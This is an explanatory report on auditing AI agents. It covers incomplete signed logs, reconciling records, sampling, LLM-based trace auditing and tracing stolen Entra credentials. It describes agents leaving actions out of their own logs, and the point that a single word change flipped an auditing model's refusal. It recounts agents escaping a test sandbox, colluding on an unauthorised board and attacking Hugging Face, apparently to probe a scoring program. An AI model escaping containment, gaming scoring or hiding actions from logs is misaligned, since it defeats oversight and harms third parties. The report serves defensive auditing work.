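Organisations often make claims about their agents that nobody can check, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao proposes that an auditor specify four things before opening any log: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed to test it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor then concludes that the records support the claim, contradict it or are insufficient to decide it, and in the last case names the missing record.

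For the backup agent, a claim in this form could be that every use of its credentials from 1 to 30 November matched a task that was open at the time, under version 3 of the task policy. An auditor could check this by comparing the services' logs of credential use with the agent platform's task records. If the task records were complete, a single use without a matching task would contradict the claim.

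Zhao lists the evidence needed for several common claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the evidence can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one in the documentation | Versions of the model, tools and controls from the run, matched with those in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
| The log contains every external action | The log, matched in both directions with an independent record that every action must reach | That no action avoided every recorded route |
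| A person approves everything the agent sends out | An approval from the authorisation server that covers each action and its arguments, and was valid at the time | What the person understood |
| The agent follows a policy | The policy's text and version, with the evidence for the two claims above | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| The logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a record the agent does not write | Events that no second record covers |

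Zhao hasn't tested the method. A test could plant known violations in a complete log, delete some entries, re-sign it, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Why a signed log may be incomplete

Companies often protect a log with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before it. If somebody changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 51. A signature on the chain shows who produced it. Together, the hashes and signature protect well against outsiders who edit old entries.

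Signed hash chains are weaker against whoever writes the log. Someone who holds the signing key can remove entry 50, recalculate every later hash and sign the new chain. If another party receives the latest hash every hour as a checkpoint, it can detect such changes to entries that a checkpoint already covers. But checkpoints don't reveal an action that the agent never logged, because the chain is still valid without it.

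Zhao proves that a log written by the audited party cannot by itself support a claim that all of that party's actions were proper. Suppose an agent sends two emails with approval and logs both. In a second case, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical and their signatures are valid, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. A verdict of "supported" would be wrong in the second case.

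A claim is easier to contradict than to support. If the approval records are complete, one email sent without approval disproves the claim that a person approves every email. To support that claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email.

Zhao also cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and false entries into logs that an agent's surrounding software keeps about itself. A hash chain over such a log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

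### Matching the two logs

The auditor should match individual entries, because totals can hide differences. Suppose the backup agent's log has 1,204 uses of its credentials in November and the services' logs have 1,206. The totals differ by only two, but matching by token identifier gives this result:

| Where the entry appears | Uses |
|---|---|
| Both logs | 1,201 |
| Agent's log only | 3 |
| Services' logs only | 5 |

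Eight entries need an explanation. Three appear only in the agent's log, and the requests may never have reached the service, or the service may have lost its entries. The five that appear only in the services' logs are more worrying. Two are the uses of the storage key. The other three could come from a thief, a person who shares the account, or the agent itself, acting through a route that its software doesn't log.

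Shared accounts can make it impossible to tell whether an agent or a person took an action. Zhao constructed an example in which a mail gateway records four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's valid, signed log contains only three. A person can also use the account, so nobody can establish who sent the fourth email unless the gateway also records which program sent each message.

The second record is useful only if neither the agent nor the team that runs it can alter the record. An identity provider's log usually meets this condition, but an agent with administrator rights over the tenant may be able to turn off logging, so the auditor should check for such rights first.

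### How many uses to examine

After these checks, most credential uses have a matching task and appear in both logs, but some may still be improper. For example, an agent may read a customer's record during a task that allows it, but for a reason the task doesn't justify. Finding such cases requires somebody to examine the details of each use, and there are too many uses to examine them all.

If a share p of all uses is improper, the chance that n randomly chosen uses include at least one improper case is:

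```
chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

If an agent misuses its credentials in 1 of every 1,000 uses, an auditor has to choose about 3,000 uses at random to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one misuse.

| Share of uses that are improper | Sample for a 95% chance of seeing one | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,600 |
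| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 46,000 |

Examining 3,000 uses at five minutes each would take one person 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. That sample is large enough only if the auditor recognises every improper use. If the auditor recognises only 80 per cent of them, the sample has to grow to about 3,750.

The figure of 3,000 also assumes that the total number of uses is much larger than the sample. If an agent used its credentials only 1,000 times and exactly one use was improper, the auditor would have to examine 950 uses for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find a single improper act by one agent, but it works better for finding a habit that many agents share.

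Auditors can review far fewer uses if they sample from a group that is more likely to contain improper ones. Suppose an audit covers 100,000 uses, of which 100 are improper. A simple rule selects 5,000 of them, for example those in which the agent read a kind of record for the first time or sent data outside the company, and 60 of these are improper. Because that is 1.2 per cent of the group, a random sample of about 250 from it has the same 95 per cent chance of including at least one improper use as a sample of 3,000 from the whole.

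The other 40 improper uses are among the 95,000 that the rule left out. The auditor should examine a sample of these as well, since a rule catches only the kinds of misuse its author thought of. A random sample of 500 has only a 19 per cent chance of including an improper use, but if it includes one, the auditor can add a rule for that kind of case.

Some misuse, such as seeking out wealthy customers, is visible only across a series of credential uses. Auditors can detect it better by sampling whole tasks and reading a summary of each, with one line for every account or customer the agent looked up.

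### Using a language model as the auditor

A language model can examine far more actions than a person, but running it on every action is expensive. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a cheaper method that sends only selected actions to a model. It works in two stages:

1. **Gate.** Fixed rules select actions. Some rules apply to one action, such as a certain kind of command. Others apply to a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out.
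2. **Audit.** A language model receives each selected action, the agent's recent records, the task description and the rules that selected the action. It labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious.

The system flags a run (one agent's attempt at one task) after one malicious label or three suspicious ones. It is meant to stop an action before the agent carries it out, but Zhang and colleagues tested it on recorded traces, which is how an auditor would use it too.

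They did not write the rules by hand. The same model that did the auditing also studied the mistakes from each round of testing and proposed new rules and audit instructions. The system kept a revision only if it improved this score:

```
score = detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (cost / original cost)
```

The original version detected 47.5 per cent of harmful runs in the training data and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of safe ones. With 0.1 deducted for cost, its score was 0.475 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.325. After five rounds it detected 95 per cent, wrongly flagged 7.5 per cent and cost less than half as much, which raised its score to 0.829.

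The final test used 149 runs of office tasks that the system had not seen before, 81 of them harmful:

| Method | Harmful runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Audits per run | Text processed per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 tokens |
| Original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 tokens |
| Revised rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 tokens |

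Tokens here are the pieces of text a language model processes, not credentials. The revised rules cut the cost by 69 per cent and halved the false alarms, but missed seven more harmful runs than auditing everything did.

Zhang and colleagues examined ten harmful runs that only the full audit had detected. In five, the rules skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks, which the trace recorded by button number instead of button text, so no rule could have identified what the agent clicked. In the other five runs, the model examined the relevant actions but judged them too mildly.

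The auditing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sometimes refused to examine a trace because of its harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Of the 59 harmful runs that the revised system flagged, 14 were flagged only because the model refused. Without those 14, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6 per cent. In one case the model refused because the task asked for screenshots taken "silently", and it accepted the same request once the researchers removed that word.

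The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from four errors in 68 safe runs. The true rate could be from about 2 to 14 per cent, and on another set of runs the false-alarm rate was 24.2 per cent. In two simulated systems of cooperating agents, the method flagged all 20 attacks and none of the 20 harmless runs, while cutting the cost by more than 80 per cent. However, the harmless runs included few actions that looked risky.

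With a false alarm rate of 5.9 per cent, an organisation with 1,000,000 sessions a day would get about 59,000 false alarms a day, so the method isn't ready to raise alerts on its own at that scale. It is more promising as a way to choose which runs people review. A harmful run was about 12 times as likely as a safe one to be flagged. If 1 in 1,000 runs is harmful, a person would need to review about 245 flagged runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one, compared with 3,000 runs chosen at random.

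This study doesn't cover slow misuse. The sequence rules apply within one trace, so they would not connect a sensitive read on Monday with an outside transfer by a new copy of the agent on Friday. An organisation could join the traces by task identifier before applying the rules, but nobody has tested that. Zhang and colleagues also assume that attackers can't alter the traces, and an auditor has to verify that assumption separately.

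### Tracing one misuse to the rest

Once an audit confirms misuse of one credential, the investigator needs to find everything that it led to:

1. Put the credential on a list, with the earliest date on which somebody may have misused it.
2. Find every token issued for it since then, and every action taken with those tokens.
3. Among those actions, look for credentials that the attacker read, created or changed.
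4. Add each of these to the list with its own date, and repeat until nothing new appears.

For the stolen storage key in the example, the list might end up like this:

| Credential | How the attacker got it | Exposed from | Later use in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage key | Unknown | 3 November | Read a settings file on 9 November |
| Database password | In the settings file | 9 November | None |
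| Software deployment key | In the settings file | 9 November | Created an access token on 20 November |
| Access token | Made with the deployment key | 20 November | One read a day |

The dates help separate the attacker from legitimate users. Uses of the deployment key before 9 November are probably the owner's, unless the key leaked some other way. The organisation should replace the database password even though nobody seems to have used it, because the attacker still has a copy and could use it next year. If the storage service doesn't log reads, the investigator can't tell which file the attacker opened and has to treat every credential in that storage as exposed.

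One key can lead a long way. The attacker at Barracuda reached about ten cloud accounts by moving through several systems and tokens.

The investigator should also search for other credentials that the same source used. Express Computer's *AI supercharges cloud attacks* reports that in the Amazon intrusion that the security firm Sygnia investigated, several credentials were active almost at once from one source with the same browser string. This kind of search can reveal stolen credentials even when no log recorded the theft. It works less well against an attacker who uses each credential in a different week from a different address.

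### A staged investigation in Entra

Matt Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, shows what this tracing looks like in real log formats, using an incident that Graeber staged in May 2026. A test agent called Agent001 added a new secret to the blueprint for production agents, which would let somebody sign in as any of those agents. No single log contained the full story:

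| Log | What it showed | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Directory changes | Agent001 added the secret, and the secret's identifier | The network address, and the fact that Agent001 was an AI agent |
| Requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface for managing a tenant | The address, the permission that allowed the request, and an identifier for the token | The fact that Agent001 was an AI agent |
| Sign-ins by application identities | That Agent001 was an AI agent, its blueprint, and the same token identifier | What the agent did with the token |

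The token identifier links the request to the exact sign-in, and an auditor can also use it to find anything else the agent did through Graph with that token. The log of directory changes has no such link, so Graeber had to match its entries by agent and time. Graeber warns that such inference is always prone to error.

Graeber's data illustrate the problem. The change log records the secret being added to the production blueprint, but the address in the matching Graph request identifies the test agent's own blueprint. In a real investigation, someone would have to establish whether the two entries describe the same change. Graeber also puts the change 56 seconds after the agent's sign-in, but the timestamps are 2 minutes and 56 seconds apart.

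The next step is to search Entra's sign-in log for the new secret's identifier. The log records which secret a blueprint used, so the search shows whether anybody has signed in with the new one. The investigator also needs to ask the agent's owner what the agent was for, find out who gave it permission to add secrets, and establish whether a planted instruction, a compromised owner or a stolen secret led to the change.

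### When hundreds of agents take part

Zhang and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

According to METR's August 2026 report, investigators could reconstruct that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scoring program worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

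The victim's log of credential uses could show many requests, but it could hardly show how the agents had cooperated or that about 500 of them had not taken part. Investigators need the agents' messages and traces for that. An agent can leave things out of any log it writes, so investigators should compare these records with the victim's log wherever they can.

### Why revoking the first credential is not enough

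Revoking a stolen credential prevents new sign-ins with it, but tokens already issued may still work, and any credentials the attacker has created do still work. Another article in the series *Entra Agent ID* (2026) demonstrates this with a staged attack. An attacker with a stolen administrator account adds a secret to a blueprint in one company's tenant. The blueprint also has an agent in a subsidiary's tenant, so the secret works there too. That agent has permission to issue temporary passes that replace a user's password and second factor, and the attacker uses this permission to take over the subsidiary's chief administrator account.

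Suppose the company disables the stolen administrator account at this point. Everything else that the attacker obtained would still be valid for a time:

| What the attacker still has | How long it lasts in the demonstration |
|---|---|
| Token for the subsidiary's agent | About one hour |
| Temporary pass for the chief administrator | Eight hours |
| Secret added to the blueprint | Almost 15 months |

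A patient attacker would value the secret most, because it can stay unused for a year without appearing in the sign-in log. The organisation therefore has to look for the moment somebody added it. The subsidiary can't see or delete the secret, because the parent company manages the blueprint. It can only disable its own agent, remove the agent's permissions, and ask the parent company to delete the secret.

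According to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*, ConnectWise's customers faced the same problem, since changes to application credentials could let the attacker keep access after the stolen credentials stopped working.

If an organisation responding to an attack replaces the passwords in a vault while the attacker still has a token that can open it, the attacker can read the new passwords. The IT services company WWT recommends first revoking the agent's credential and disabling its identity, then relying on continuous access evaluation to cancel tokens already issued. With continuous access evaluation, the identity provider notifies services of a revocation, and they reject the token before it expires. This works only for services and tokens that support it. In Graeber's sign-in logs, the agent's token was marked as supporting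 it, but the blueprint's token was not.

A reasonable order is therefore to save the logs, disable the agent and its blueprint, cancel their tokens or wait for them to expire, and delete every secret, account and permission the attacker added. The organisation can then replace each credential the attacker could have read. WorkOS replaced the credentials for connected services after the researcher's agent broke into its sales application, according to Help Net Security.

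Disabling the blueprint also stops every other agent built from it, which may interrupt legitimate work. The organisation can move essential agents to a new blueprint, but should give them only the credentials that the audit found they needed.

Finally, the organisation should try the old credential and any saved token on every service to confirm that each refuses them. It should also keep an alert on the revoked credentials, since a later attempt to use them would suggest that the attacker is still trying to get back in.
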